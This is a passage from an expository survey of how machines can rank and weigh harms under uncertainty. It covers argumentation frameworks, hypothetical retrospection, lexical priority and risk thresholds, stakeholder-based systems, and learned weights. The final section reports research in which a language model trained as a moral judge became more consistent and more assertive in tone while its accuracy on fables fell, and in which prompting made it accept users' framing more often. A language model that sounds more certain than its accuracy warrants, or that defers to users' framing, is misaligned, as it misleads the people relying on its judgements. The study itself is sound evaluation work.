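Plan X seems better because it carries the same risk of each major harm without the bruise. But in each condition, the results of the two plans are incommensurable, so a program that compares them one condition at a time won't rank X higher. Hare thinks one should choose X. A program can choose X if it instead compares the plans by their overall chances of each harm.

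### Checking every completion

A program can also look for conclusions that do not depend on the missing part of the ranking. Researchers call each way of settling what is uncertain a completion. Mailly and Rossit study frameworks in which some arguments may or may not be present, and combine completions with the two kinds of acceptance:

| The argument belongs to | In at least one completion | In every completion |
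|---|---|---|
| Some extension | Possibly credulously accepted | Necessarily credulously accepted |
| Every extension | Possibly sceptically accepted | Necessarily sceptically accepted |

The same definitions work for uncertain rankings. M is possibly sceptically accepted, because it belongs to the only preferred extension if blindness is worse. It is not necessarily accepted in either sense, because it belongs to no extension if losing both legs is worse. The same is true of T, with the harms reversed.

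This can eliminate other options, even though it does not settle whom to treat. Let W be an argument for waiting for a second team, which will arrive too late for both patients. Waiting leads to both harms, so W is weaker than M and T in every completion. Every preferred extension contains M or T, and both defeat W, so the program can rule out waiting. The grounded extension is less helpful here because it is empty if M and T defeat each other, which leaves W undecided.

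Mailly and Rossit use completions to test whether an argument is stable, meaning that no argument someone might add later could change its status. A hospital program could use a similar test to decide when to ask for help. If the verdict is the same in every completion, nobody needs to rank the remaining harms.

*Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* applies completions to rankings of arguments in ASPIC+. Some preferences in the ranking are certain and others are uncertain. A completion keeps all the certain preferences and adds any selection of the uncertain ones. The original motivation is that one agent may not know how another ranks the arguments, but the designer could equally be the one who is uncertain.

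If the uncertain part contains "M is at least as strong as T" and "T is at least as strong as M", there are four completions:

| Preferences added | Meaning | Defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Unranked | M and T defeat each other |
| Only the first | M is stronger | M defeats T |
| Only the second | T is stronger | T defeats M |
| Both | Equally strong | M and T defeat each other |

The first and last completions produce the same framework, so there are only three different frameworks. A "completion" here need not rank every pair.

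The paper then asks whether a designer could leave out the ranking and simply mark some defeats as uncertain. Its main results are mostly negative:

- Marking each defeat as uncertain is not enough. It would allow a completion in which neither M nor T defeats the other, so the program could accept both.
- Requiring at least one of the two defeats solves this problem but not all others. For example, if a camera's report defeats the claim that there is a pedestrian ahead, it must also defeat the argument for swerving that depends on this claim.
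- Requirements of this second kind, where one defeat implies another, are not enough on their own either.
- Some uncertain defeats cannot come from an uncertain ranking. No ranking could determine whether an argument defeats itself, for example.

Frameworks that allow any kind of dependency between defeats can represent every uncertain ranking. The paper conjectures that combining the two kinds of requirement above is enough, but this is unproved. A proof would help to establish how much computation such rankings require. For uncertain rules and premises, Proietti and Yuste-Ginel (2026) found a simpler answer in *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises*. There, it is enough to use requirements that if one argument is present, another must be too.

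The number of completions grows quickly. *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) gives an upper limit of 2ⁿ completions for n uncertain arguments and attacks. If preferences are uncertain in both directions, ten unranked pairs of arguments give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Mailly and Rossit report that efficient software exists for related problems that are intractable in theory.

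Some completions also make no sense as rankings of harm, because the 2026 framework does not require preferences to be transitive. A completion could rank blindness as worse than losing both legs, and losing both legs as worse than blindness with a bruise. Since blindness with a bruise is worse than blindness alone, the ranking is a cycle. A designer who uses the method to rank harms by severity should exclude such completions.

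Wang suggests a method that avoids these cycles, though it is untested and would probably be slower and more expensive than using a single score. The program uses several scoring models with slightly different weights, and ranks one harm as worse than another only if every model does. For example, one model might score blindness at 85 and losing both legs at 80, while another reverses these scores. Both score a bruise at 1. The two models give opposite answers about whom to treat, and adding a bruise to Maria's harm does not change either answer. If all the models gave the two harms the same score, the program would treat them as tied, and a bruise would break the tie.

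With six bruises, however, both models would support operating on Maria, because even the second would score her harm at 86 and Tom's at 85. The designer therefore has to decide how far apart the models' weights should be, since this determines how many bruises it takes for the models to agree.

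## When it is uncertain what harm will follow

In the example of Tom and Maria, it was certain what would happen to each patient without surgery. In real cases, this would rarely be certain. The scan that shows the damage to Maria's eyes might be wrong, and the operation might fail even if the scan is right.

Whether the scan is right is a question of fact, so people can argue about it. A technician might object that the scanner was faulty that morning, and the program can weigh this objection as it would weigh a camera's data against a sensor's. But everyone may agree that the operation fails one time in ten, and nobody can show by argument beforehand whether it will fail this time. The program then has to decide how much weight to give a harm that only might happen.

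### Certainty and importance on one scale

In *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions*, Amgoud and Prade (2009) separate arguments for beliefs from arguments for options. Their program first evaluates both kinds, using acceptance rules like Dung's, and then compares the options in pairs. In *Using arguments for making decisions*, Amgoud and Prade (2012) show how to calculate the strength of an argument for an option.

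Each piece of knowledge has a level of certainty and each goal has a level of priority. An argument for a decision then has two scores:

- Its certainty is the level of the least certain piece of knowledge it uses.
- Its satisfaction depends on the most important goal that it does not show the decision will achieve. The more important that goal is, the lower the score.

The argument's strength is the lower of the two scores.

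Their example is whether to take an umbrella on a cloudy day. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, and satisfaction is 10 minus the priority of the most important missed goal. Staying dry has a priority of 10, and carrying nothing has a priority of 3. Taking the umbrella will certainly keep the person dry but misses the goal of carrying nothing, so the argument for taking it has a strength of min(10, 7) = 7. Without it, the person might get wet, so the argument for leaving it has a strength of min(10, 0) = 0, and the program recommends taking the umbrella.

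Now suppose a forecast makes it certain to level 8 that it will not rain. Leaving the umbrella at home then achieves both goals, and the argument for it has a strength of min(8, 10) = 8. This is higher than 7, so the program recommends leaving it at home.

The same calculation is more troubling if the two goals are to avoid a death and to avoid a bruise, because the program would accept some risk of a death to avoid a bruise that is certain. A designer could prevent this by lowering the priority of avoiding a bruise to 1, which would raise the strength of the argument for accepting the bruise to 9. But the designer would then be judging whether a certainty of 8 outweighs a bruise. Amgoud and Prade explicitly assume that such comparisons are possible, because they put certainty and priority on the same scale. Ranking a sensor's reliability against damage to a car requires the same assumption.

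This version of the method is cautious, since it credits a decision only with goals it can be shown to achieve. An optimistic version looks at the arguments against each decision instead. Such an argument is weak if its knowledge is uncertain or the goal it concerns is unimportant:

weakness = max(10 − certainty, 10 − priority)

The argument against taking the umbrella has a weakness of max(0, 7) = 7. If rain is certain to level 6, the argument against leaving it behind has a weakness of max(4, 0) = 4, so the program still takes the umbrella. If rain is certain only to level 2, the weakness of the argument against leaving the umbrella rises to 8, so the program leaves it.

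The main advantage is that the designer needs only an order of levels, not exact probabilities or utilities. However, the cautious version counts only the most important missed goal, so missing ten goals of equal priority is no worse than missing one. *A unified setting for inference and decision* (2012) also objects that this way of combining certainty and importance gives them equal weight. For example, if one argument scores 3 for certainty and 2 for importance and another scores 1 and 5, comparing each argument's lower score favours the first, but someone who cared more about importance might prefer the second.

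### Looking back from each outcome

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* uses probabilities instead of levels of certainty. Kolker and colleagues base their program on hypothetical retrospection, a procedure by Hansson. For each way an action could turn out, the decision-maker imagines looking back and asks whether the choice was a mistake, given what they knew at the time.

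In Hansson's example, someone can either take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. They should toss the coin. Even if they lose and get nothing, they can defend the choice because they had a good chance of something much better. If they take the apple, they have to admit that they passed up that chance.

The program follows four steps:

1. It takes a list of each action's possible outcomes and their probabilities, which the designer has to supply.
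2. For each outcome, it builds an argument that the action was acceptable.
3. It compares each argument with every argument for a different action and decides which attacks to add.
4. For each action, it adds up the probabilities of the outcomes whose arguments have no attacker. It chooses the action with the highest total, which is called its acceptability.

In the third step, the program asks two critical questions to decide whether the argument from outcome 1 attacks the argument from outcome 2:

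- Did outcome 2 violate a moral principle that outcome 1 did not?
- Was the action behind outcome 2 more likely to violate that principle than the action behind outcome 1?

For a utilitarian principle, the attack exists only if outcome 1 had more utility and its action had more expected utility. Expected utility is the average utility of an action's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The second question prevents attacks on choices that were reasonable but unlucky. In the coin example, getting the apple is better than losing the toss, so the first answer is yes. But tossing the coin had better prospects, so the second answer is no and there is no attack.

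All the arguments use the same information, so they never conflict over the facts. The program also doesn't compute an extension. An attack counts even if another argument attacks the attacker, so there is no reinstatement.

If the designer uses only one utility scale, the second question determines the result. Unless there is a tie, no argument can attack the action with the highest expected utility, so the program always chooses it. The arguments then just explain the choice. They can change it only when there are several classes of utility or several principles.

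Designers who don't know exact probabilities can use words instead. The program converts the words to numbers using a table by the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent, in which "probable" means 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" means 93%, give or take 6.

### The library test

Kolker and colleagues test the program on the library system that can recommend a book by using other students' data. If it recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student will use it. The student has a 70% chance of passing the test with the book and a 30% chance without it. There is also a 5% chance that the other students will find out.

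The student's overall chance of passing is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% if the system recommends the book and 30% if it ignores it. The other expected utilities in this table follow from the same probabilities:

| What counts | Recommend | Ignore | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, others finding out −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
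| Passing is worth 1, others finding out −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |
| Others finding out is −1 in a higher class | −0.05 in that class | 0 in that class | Ignore |
| Passing is worth 1, misusing data is forbidden | 0.54 | 0.30 | Ignore |

In the first two settings, only the argument for ignoring the book and seeing the student fail has an attacker. Recommending the book is fully acceptable. In the third setting, the expected utilities are almost equal, and the choice would change back if finding out were worth −4.7 instead of −5.

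The fourth setting uses utility classes, so a 5% chance of a harm in the higher class outweighs the student's better chance of passing, as would a one-in-a-million chance.

In the last setting, misusing the data is a forbidden state, meaning a fact that a rule prohibits. Recommending the book always misuses the data, so every argument for it is attacked and its acceptability is 0. Passing the test still counts, so the argument in which the program ignores the book and the student fails is also attacked. The paper gives the probability of this outcome as 0.3 in one place and 0.7 in another, but its model implies 0.7 because the student has a 30% chance of passing without the book. Ignoring the book therefore has an acceptability of 0.3, which is enough for the program to choose it.

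A forbidden state is therefore not an absolute ban in this method. If the student were certain to fail without the book, ignoring it would also have an acceptability of 0, and the two actions would tie. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that combining incompatible theories can produce solutions that are the "worst of both worlds".

### Planning and the lost insulin

The 2023 program evaluates single actions. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* extends the method to policies, which specify what to do in each situation that might arise. The extended method builds an argument for each history, or course of events that could follow from a policy.

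In the test case, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from Carla's house. The case comes from Jules Coleman's book *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), and Atkinson and Bench-Capon later adapted it for machine ethics. Kolker and colleagues add probabilities to the case, because the insulin might not save Hal, and Carla might need it herself.

In a simple version, Hal's next delivery is two hours away. For each hour he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying. If he takes Carla's insulin, the possible outcomes are:

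| Outcome | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.60 | 0 |
| Only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Both die | 0.10 | −20 |

The expected utility of taking the insulin is −1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −5. If Hal waits for both hours, he has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance of surviving, which gives an expected utility of −8.4. A utilitarian theory therefore favours taking the insulin, while a theory that forbids any chance of stealing favours waiting.

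The program chooses the policy with the lowest "non-acceptability". For each history, it multiplies the probability by the number of attacks on the argument, and then adds up the results:

N(π) = the sum of P(h) × (number of attacks on the argument from h) over all histories h of policy π

Kolker and colleagues describe this score as the probability of ending in an outcome that a moral theory would regret, counted for each theory. The formula can give a higher figure than that probability, because several arguments based on the same theory can attack one history. Taken literally, the formula would also let a designer raise a policy's score by splitting a rival policy's history into two.

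In the full experiment, the delivery is 200 minutes away, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each ten minutes he goes without insulin. If he goes to Carla's house, he has a 20% chance of being arrested and forced to wait. He can leave Carla a large sum of money, which has a 70% chance of covering the cost of the insulin, or a small sum, which has a 10% chance. Without her insulin, Carla has a 10% chance of dying in each ten minutes.

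One theory considers only Hal's welfare and another considers only Carla's. A third forbids stealing, and a fourth permits it if Hal compensates her. The program gave these results:

| Priorities | Hal's expected utility | Carla's expected utility | Non-acceptability | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 | Steal |
| Carla above Hal | −10.21 | 0 | 0 | Wait |
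| Hal above Carla | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 | Steal |
| Hal, Carla and the ban on stealing equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 | Steal |
| Hal and the compensation rule equal, Carla below | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.147 | Steal and leave the large sum |

Kolker and colleagues say the first result matches intuition because Hal's life is at greater risk. The decision is still close. Compared with waiting, stealing raises Hal's expected utility by 1.28 and lowers Carla's by 1.10. Kolker and colleagues suggest the non-acceptability is above zero because Hal may steal the insulin and die anyway.

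Adding the ban on stealing at equal rank makes stealing harder to defend but does not prevent it. Non-acceptability is lower with the compensation rule than with the ban, but the two runs also rank Carla differently, so the difference may not be due to the rule alone.

In two more runs, Hal had the goal of getting insulin and a limit on how much the plan could cost. Both times, the program chose the plan within the limit that was best for Carla, and her expected utility was −0.77.

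Each run took less than a tenth of a second, but the model had only 286 combinations of situation and time. The number of histories can grow exponentially, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

The second row of the table shows the effect of strict priority under uncertainty. When Carla ranks first, no risk to her is permissible, so Hal has to stay at home. By the experiment's figures, his chance of surviving until the delivery is 0.4²⁰, or about 1 in 91 million. The program's output would be the same if taking the insulin exposed Carla to a risk of one in a billion.

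### A very small chance of a very serious harm

Suppose a hospital program has to choose between two treatments for a thousand patients. Treatment A will leave all of them with severe injuries. Treatment B will cure them, but with a one-in-a-billion chance that one will die. The program's designer has put deaths in a higher utility class than injuries.

Treatment A has the better expected utility in the higher class because it carries no risk of death. This protects its argument from attack and gives it an acceptability of 1. The argument for B is attacked only in the outcome where someone dies, so its acceptability is 0.999999999. The program chooses A, and a thousand people suffer severe injuries.

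Kolker and colleagues (2023) concede that higher classes take priority "no matter how remote their probabilities". Their example is someone who gives up a lifetime supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday. They conclude that expected utility "clearly has a part to play", but do not say how to combine it with the classes.

Philosophers have raised a similar objection to absolute moral rules. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) imagine a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but nobody knows whether he intends to kill them. A theory that absolutely forbids killing him if he is innocent needs a threshold for how likely his innocence must be for the ban to apply.

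Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory in which one reason outweighs any amount of another. He considers three ways such a theory could treat risk:

- Any risk of violating the higher reason is decisive. This is too strict, because almost every action has some chance of violating it.
- Only a certain violation is decisive. The priority then almost never matters, because almost nothing is certain.
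- A risk is decisive only above some threshold.

Criminal trials show the difficulty. If punishing an innocent person is always wrong and any risk of doing so rules out punishment, courts can never punish anyone. But if they accept some risk, they will eventually punish someone innocent.

Giving a death infinite disutility does not help, because every risk of death then has the same expected disutility. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three medicines that would all cure a fatal disease. One has a 20% chance of killing the patient, another has a 1% chance and the last has a tiny chance. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so the doctor may choose any of the three. With utility classes, the doctor compares the probabilities within the highest class and has to choose the safest medicine. But utility classes would also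 forbid driving to a pharmacy to treat a friend's headache, because the drive could kill someone.

Another option is to give each additional minor harm less weight than the one before. Smith describes a scale on which one headache has a disutility of 1, two have 1.5, three have 1.75 and so on, while a death has 2. No number of headaches can then be as bad as a certain death. But a 50% chance of a death has an expected disutility of only 1, so two headaches outweigh it. Smith objects that this scale values people's well-being differently, since one person's headache counts for less if others have headaches too.

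### Thresholds and combined risks

A threshold seems a natural compromise, and Wongpiromsarn's driving rules already treat risks below a set level as equally acceptable. A program could ignore any chance of death below, say, 1 in 1,000 and use the lower levels of the ranking to decide.

The threshold causes problems when risks add up. Suppose a car can make two manoeuvres, each of which prevents many injuries but has a 0.0009 chance of killing someone. Each risk is below the threshold, so the car may make either manoeuvre, whether or not it makes the other. If it makes both, the chance of at least one death is about 0.0018, which is above the threshold. A program that decides one step at a time would make both manoeuvres, but a program that evaluates whole policies would reject that plan.

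Huemer argues that this violates a plausible principle, which he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is acceptable to do A whether or not one does B, and acceptable to do B whether or not one does A, it should be acceptable to do both.

A designer could apply the threshold to whole sequences of actions. Huemer objects that even if a court system convicted people only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, its chance of having convicted an innocent person would exceed the threshold after millions of trials. It is also unclear whose actions should count towards a sequence. If each juror had to stay below the threshold across all their trials, the standard of proof in a trial would depend on which juries its jurors had served on before.

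A car manufacturer would have the same problem. It could apply the threshold to each manoeuvre, each journey, each car or the whole fleet. If a million cars each took one 0.0009 risk of killing someone, about 900 people would die, although no manoeuvre exceeded the threshold. If the threshold applied to the whole fleet, hardly any car could drive.

The threshold could instead limit the risk to each individual. Huemer tests this idea with a case in which a soldier has three ways to end a just war, each of which would save many more people than it would kill. The threshold in this case is a 10% chance of killing any particular innocent person.

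| Tactic | Risk to each innocent person | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent | 10.1% | No |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who have a 10% chance of all being innocent | 10% | Yes |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent people | 10% | Yes |

The rule forbids a tactic that would probably kill nobody innocent and permits one that will certainly kill a million innocent people.

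Huemer's solution is to give up strict priority. If a violation that is certain to occur has a finite weight W, one that occurs with probability p has weight p × W. This handles small risks easily, but it also lets enough injuries outweigh a death, and many designers introduced separate levels to prevent that.

### How finely to divide the outcomes

Smith points out another problem with thresholds. Dividing the outcomes differently can change the verdict, even though the danger is the same. Suppose that someone can relieve a friend's headache with a pill from a pile of ten million, ten of which are poisoned, and that the threshold is 1 in 5 million. If "the friend takes a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is 1 in a million, so the program has to consider it. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and the program ignores all ten.

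If every harmless pill is a separate outcome too, all ten million outcomes fall below the threshold and the program has nothing to compare. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), which defends strict priorities, avoids this by measuring each outcome's probability relative to the most likely outcome's. The program then never ignores every outcome, but Smith shows that its verdict can still depend on how the designer divides the outcomes.

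In hypothetical retrospection, the designer supplies the list of outcomes. If the method ignores outcomes below a probability threshold, a designer could hide a serious danger by splitting it into more specific outcomes, each too improbable to count. Splitting an outcome does not change an action's expected utility when there is no threshold.

### Later replies

Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* addresses the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary. It seems odd that an action could be entirely permissible with a 27% chance of breaking a promise but strictly forbidden with a 28% chance. Tarsney derives a threshold from a principle called stochastic dominance. Option X dominates option Y if X is at least as likely as Y to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level.

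In his example, someone has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house:

| Option | If they promised | If they did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the house | +∞ | +5 |
| Go to the game | −∞ | +20 |

If the chance that they made the promise is at least 50%, painting dominates going to the game. For example, if the chance is exactly 50%, both options are equally likely to reach +20, but painting is more likely to reach +5 or +∞. Below 50%, going to the game is more likely to reach +20, so neither option dominates.

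A threshold of 50% seems far too high for a risk of death. The result also depends on treating a kept promise as infinitely good. If avoiding a death has only ordinary positive value, a risky option can always offer some chance of a better result than the safe one, and dominance rules out the risky option only if the death is certain. Tarsney offers a reply to the problem of combined risks, but he calls the reply "intuitively imperfect".

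According to Tarsney, the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs suggests that a risky action is permissible only if the agent knows that it will not violate the rule. This test replaces the numerical threshold, but a designer would still have to define what counts as knowledge for a program.

Smith still ignores some risks, but now identifies them by how abnormal the outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need. If a sober driver in a car in good condition had a fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy, something unusual must have happened, such as a brake failure. If someone picks a pill at random and it turns out to be poisoned, no special explanation is needed. The program may therefore ignore the accident but not the poisoned pill, even if they are equally likely. It still uses probabilities to compare the remaining outcomes.

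This solves the problem of dividing outcomes. In Smith's model, the abnormality of "X or Y" is the lower of the two:

ab(X or Y) = min(ab(X), ab(Y))

Each poisoned pill needs as little explanation as the whole group, so listing the pills separately does not make the danger disappear.

The same formula does not account for how small risks add up. If a fatal accident is equally abnormal on each of a billion drives, an accident on at least one of them is just as abnormal as an accident on any particular one. At a risk of 1 in 10 million per drive, about a hundred of those drives would end in a death, yet under the formula a manufacturer could be allowed to ignore the whole danger.

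## Who sets the ranking and how it can be challenged

Anyone who ranks harms for a machine has an interest in the result, as a car manufacturer would if it could decide which dangers its cars may ignore. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Jiminy Advisor* that a machine whose morality comes from a single party will favour that party and underplay everyone else's interests. The people with a stake in a self-driving car include regulators, the manufacturer, the owner and pedestrians who never chose to deal with it.

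### Guidelines, courts and fables

A German committee formed in 2016 wrote ethical guidelines for automated vehicles. In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) point out that these guidelines are firm mainly where few people would disagree. The guidelines strictly prohibit distinctions based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, so a designer who follows them has to treat two deaths as equally bad whoever dies.

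The guidelines are much less clear about numbers. One rule prohibits offsetting victims against one another but allows that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", so it is uncertain whether a designer may rank five deaths as worse than one. The same rule forbids those who create a traffic risk to sacrifice people who had no part in it. A published explanation adds that a car may neither save its driver unconditionally nor put the driver last. Awad and colleagues find this vagueness understandable, because every committee member would have had to stand behind a clear answer, including those who disagreed with it.

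Courts have to reach a decision even when values conflict. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Rules are Made to be Broken*, therefore suggest deriving a ranking of values from court decisions, and describe several methods. The AGATHA system forms a theory about which values outrank which, then looks for one that explains more of the past cases. Another method starts with a set of arguments that should be accepted and finds the rankings that would produce this result. If there are several such rankings, the method gives only a partial order.

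Bench-Capon and Modgil do not propose data mining for this purpose, because a rule found that way gets its authority from the number of cases that support it. They are interested in exceptions, which a single court case can establish. A ranking based on old decisions may also need revision, because courts change their minds. In 1972, Justice Marshall of the US Supreme Court wrote that precedent would sometimes "bow to changing values".

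Their other source is stories that recommend one value over another, but stories can disagree. In the fable, the ant refuses to feed the grasshopper, while in the parable of the prodigal son, the father welcomes his son back and feeds him. The same formal model fits both stories. The difference may be justified because the son repents and his father will probably have to show compassion only once. But a program could take this into account only if its model included repentance and past behaviour.

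If several rankings fit a society's decisions, Bench-Capon and Modgil think it may be useful for different machines to use different ones, as people in different social roles do. Different rankings seem less attractive for two cars that are about to collide and have to predict each other's choices. Court decisions and fables also show more clearly that life outranks property than how many injuries are as bad as a death.

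### Asking the public

Awad and colleagues want the public to help settle the questions that committees leave open. They borrow dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose between two outcomes of a crash. In their proposal, researchers write short scenarios that systematically vary the conflicting values, collect people's choices, and use machine learning to extract a principle. The principle is both a rule for the machine and a policy that people can read.

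The learning method is inductive logic programming, which searches for a rule that fits all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Each action gets a whole number for each duty, showing how far the action satisfies or violates it. The program compares two actions by the differences between these numbers.

In one illustration, a patient refuses medication, and a care robot can either accept the refusal or notify a doctor. The program might learn this principle:

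notify if Δharm ≥ 1, or if Δbenefit ≥ 2 and Δautonomy ≥ −1

Here, Δharm is how much better notifying the doctor satisfies the duty to minimise harm than accepting the refusal does. The other two differences are defined the same way for the duties to maximise benefit and autonomy. The robot therefore notifies the doctor if accepting the refusal would cause any harm. It also does so if the patient would otherwise lose a substantial benefit and notifying the doctor would reduce autonomy only slightly.

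The condition about harm sets no limit on the loss of autonomy, so the principle gives harm lexical priority, meaning that even the slightest harm outweighs any amount of autonomy. People who disagree with this ranking can trace it to that condition and object to it.

The method requires a consensus about the examples, which is hard to get on the most disputed questions. In the 42-country survey of trolley cases, respondents were almost evenly split on whether to push the man off the footbridge. A designer could use the majority's answer, but Awad and colleagues acknowledge that a majority could impose its interests on a minority. They also note that people can be biased, poorly informed or influenced by irrelevant details. Clearer scenarios and controlled experiments should reduce some of these problems, but would not protect a minority that understands the question but is outvoted.

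People's answers may also depend on their role. Liao and colleagues note that pedestrians would prefer a car that hits a wall and kills its one passenger to a car that kills several pedestrians, but that they would not want to buy the car that kills its passenger. The same people could therefore rank harms differently when surveyed as car buyers than when surveyed as pedestrians.

### Giving each party its own arguments

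In Jiminy, a program by Liao and colleagues, each stakeholder supplies norms in advance, and the program uses them to build arguments about what the machine should do. The norms are public, so other stakeholders can examine them. Liao and colleagues reject majority rule, and they avoid a fixed ranking of stakeholders because people may not agree on one.

The main example is a smart speaker that records conversations and detects a threat to many lives. It has three stakeholders:

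- The law requires the speaker to comply with the law, and requires companies that do business in Norway to follow the GDPR, the European data protection regulation.
- The user wants the speaker to protect privacy, but also to report grave dangers to society.
- The manufacturer wants the speaker to collect data without permission if it detects a critical danger.

Jiminy first looks at each stakeholder's arguments separately. The user's argument for privacy defeats the user's own argument for reporting the threat, so the three stakeholders recommend protecting privacy, complying with the law and collecting data. In this model, each of these recommendations conflicts with the other two. Jiminy then has three ways to resolve the dilemma:

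1. **Combine the arguments.** Jiminy puts everyone's arguments into one framework, where one stakeholder's argument can defeat another's. Two options remain: collect data and report the threat, or protect privacy.
2. **Combine the norms.** Jiminy builds new arguments that use norms from several stakeholders. The manufacturer's norms imply that it does business in Norway, and the law says that such companies must follow the GDPR. Together, they give a new argument for following the GDPR. This makes the dilemma worse, because there are now three options.
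3. **Rank the stakeholders.** Jiminy applies its own rules about who takes priority in the circumstances. The law outranks the manufacturer if the device collects data, and outranks the user if there is a critical danger. The speaker therefore complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the threat, at the cost of the user's privacy.

Combining norms can also resolve a dilemma. If the law permitted companies in Norway not to protect privacy, instead of requiring them to follow the GDPR, this permission would defeat the arguments for privacy and for collecting data. The speaker would then comply with the law and report the threat, and Jiminy would not have to rank anyone.

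In this system, the danger determines whose norms take priority, but the program never compares the threatened deaths with the loss of privacy. If there were no danger, the user would outrank the law. Someone has to write these priority rules. Liao and colleagues take them as given and say that their source depends on the application.

The rules are at least a last resort. For sensitive decisions, Liao and colleagues suggest stakeholders could agree to stop at the earliest stage that resolves the dilemma, so that no stakeholder gets priority unnecessarily. A self-driving car has less time, so it could start with the separate arguments and work through the later stages until it has to act.

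### Learning weights from cases

People often find it easier to judge a particular case than to say how much each reason weighs. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, uses an algorithm to infer the weights from such judgements.

In this model, each reason counts for or against an option and has a weight. Other considerations can strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason. The simplest version adds up the weights of the reasons for each option, subtracts the weights of the reasons against it, and permits the option with the highest total. Ranking by severity is a special case in which the reasons are consequences and each is weighted by its severity.

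In their example, someone has promised their mother to eat a piece of cake, but their hungry niece would like it. The promise and the person's own pleasure each have a weight of 2, so eating the cake scores 4. The niece's hunger has a weight of 3 and her pleasure a weight of 2, but she has stolen a toy, which counts 3 against giving her the cake, so giving it to her scores 2. Then the mother cancels the promise, and it turns out that the niece regrets the theft, which reduces the theft's weight from 3 to 1. Eating the cake now scores 2 and giving it away scores 4, so the niece should get the cake.

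To learn the weights, the algorithm needs a list of the considerations that apply in each case and the options that are permissible. It starts with ten sets of weights and scores each by how many cases it gets right. It then keeps some of the best sets, combines others, changes some weights at random and repeats the process for 100 generations.

Alcaraz and colleagues trained the algorithm on 200 cases and tested it on 300 others:

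| Test | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| 50 considerations | 90–95% |
| 100 considerations | Over 80% |
| 50 considerations, with a 40% chance of replacing each training answer with a random one | 91–95% |
| Equal weights, without learning | 62–73% |

The ranges cover four ways of calculating how considerations affect each other, except in the second row, which uses only the simplest.

Unlike inductive logic programming, this method can learn from inconsistent examples. However, all the cases were artificial. A computer generated the considerations and their weights, calculated the correct verdicts and hid the weights from the algorithm. The results show that the algorithm works well if moral judgements have this structure, but they are not evidence that people's judgements have it. Alcaraz and colleagues say the method is not ready for real-world use.

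A shared bias is also harder to deal with than the random errors in the test. If all the experts who judged the training cases gave too little weight to cyclists' injuries, the algorithm would learn to do the same.

The result for equal weights suggests that many verdicts depend mainly on which considerations are on the list. In the tests, learning the weights added only 22 to 28 percentage points. Whoever writes the list may therefore have more influence than whoever sets the weights, at least if real cases resemble the artificial ones.

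*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a program that learns both the reasons and their priorities from feedback. A simulated robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. There may be people on the bridge, whom it could push into the water, and people in the water, who will drown unless it rescues them. A "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, corrects the robot. If it ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds a corresponding rule. Feedback can also teach the robot which of two conflicting obligations takes priority.

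The robot's decisions are only as good as this feedback. In one of Dargasz's examples, the robot has learned to put rescue first, so it pushes someone off the bridge to save a drowning person. Dargasz calls this reasoning arguably sound. Many people who would not push the man off the footbridge would disagree, especially since the person the robot pushes could drown too. A simple program acted as the judge in the experiments, so they did not test what happens when human judges disagree.

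### Using a language model as the judge

A designer could also ask a language model which of two harms is worse, then swap the order of the options to check whether the answer changes. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found that a model can improve on this test without getting better at moral judgement.

They collected 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to confirm that no action could satisfy both duties. For each dilemma, a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family argued from the standpoint of five ethical theories in turn. It wrote eight competing arguments each time and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the arguments it preferred. The researchers then tested the model on other material:

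| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model also gave far more direct answers and used words such as "must" and "should" more often, so it sounded more certain even though its accuracy on the fables had fallen.

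Adding four carefully chosen examples to the prompt, without any training, reduced the rate of verdict changes to 2.1% and the rate of siding with the narrator to 26.8%. But the model then accepted the user's framing 29.0% of the time.

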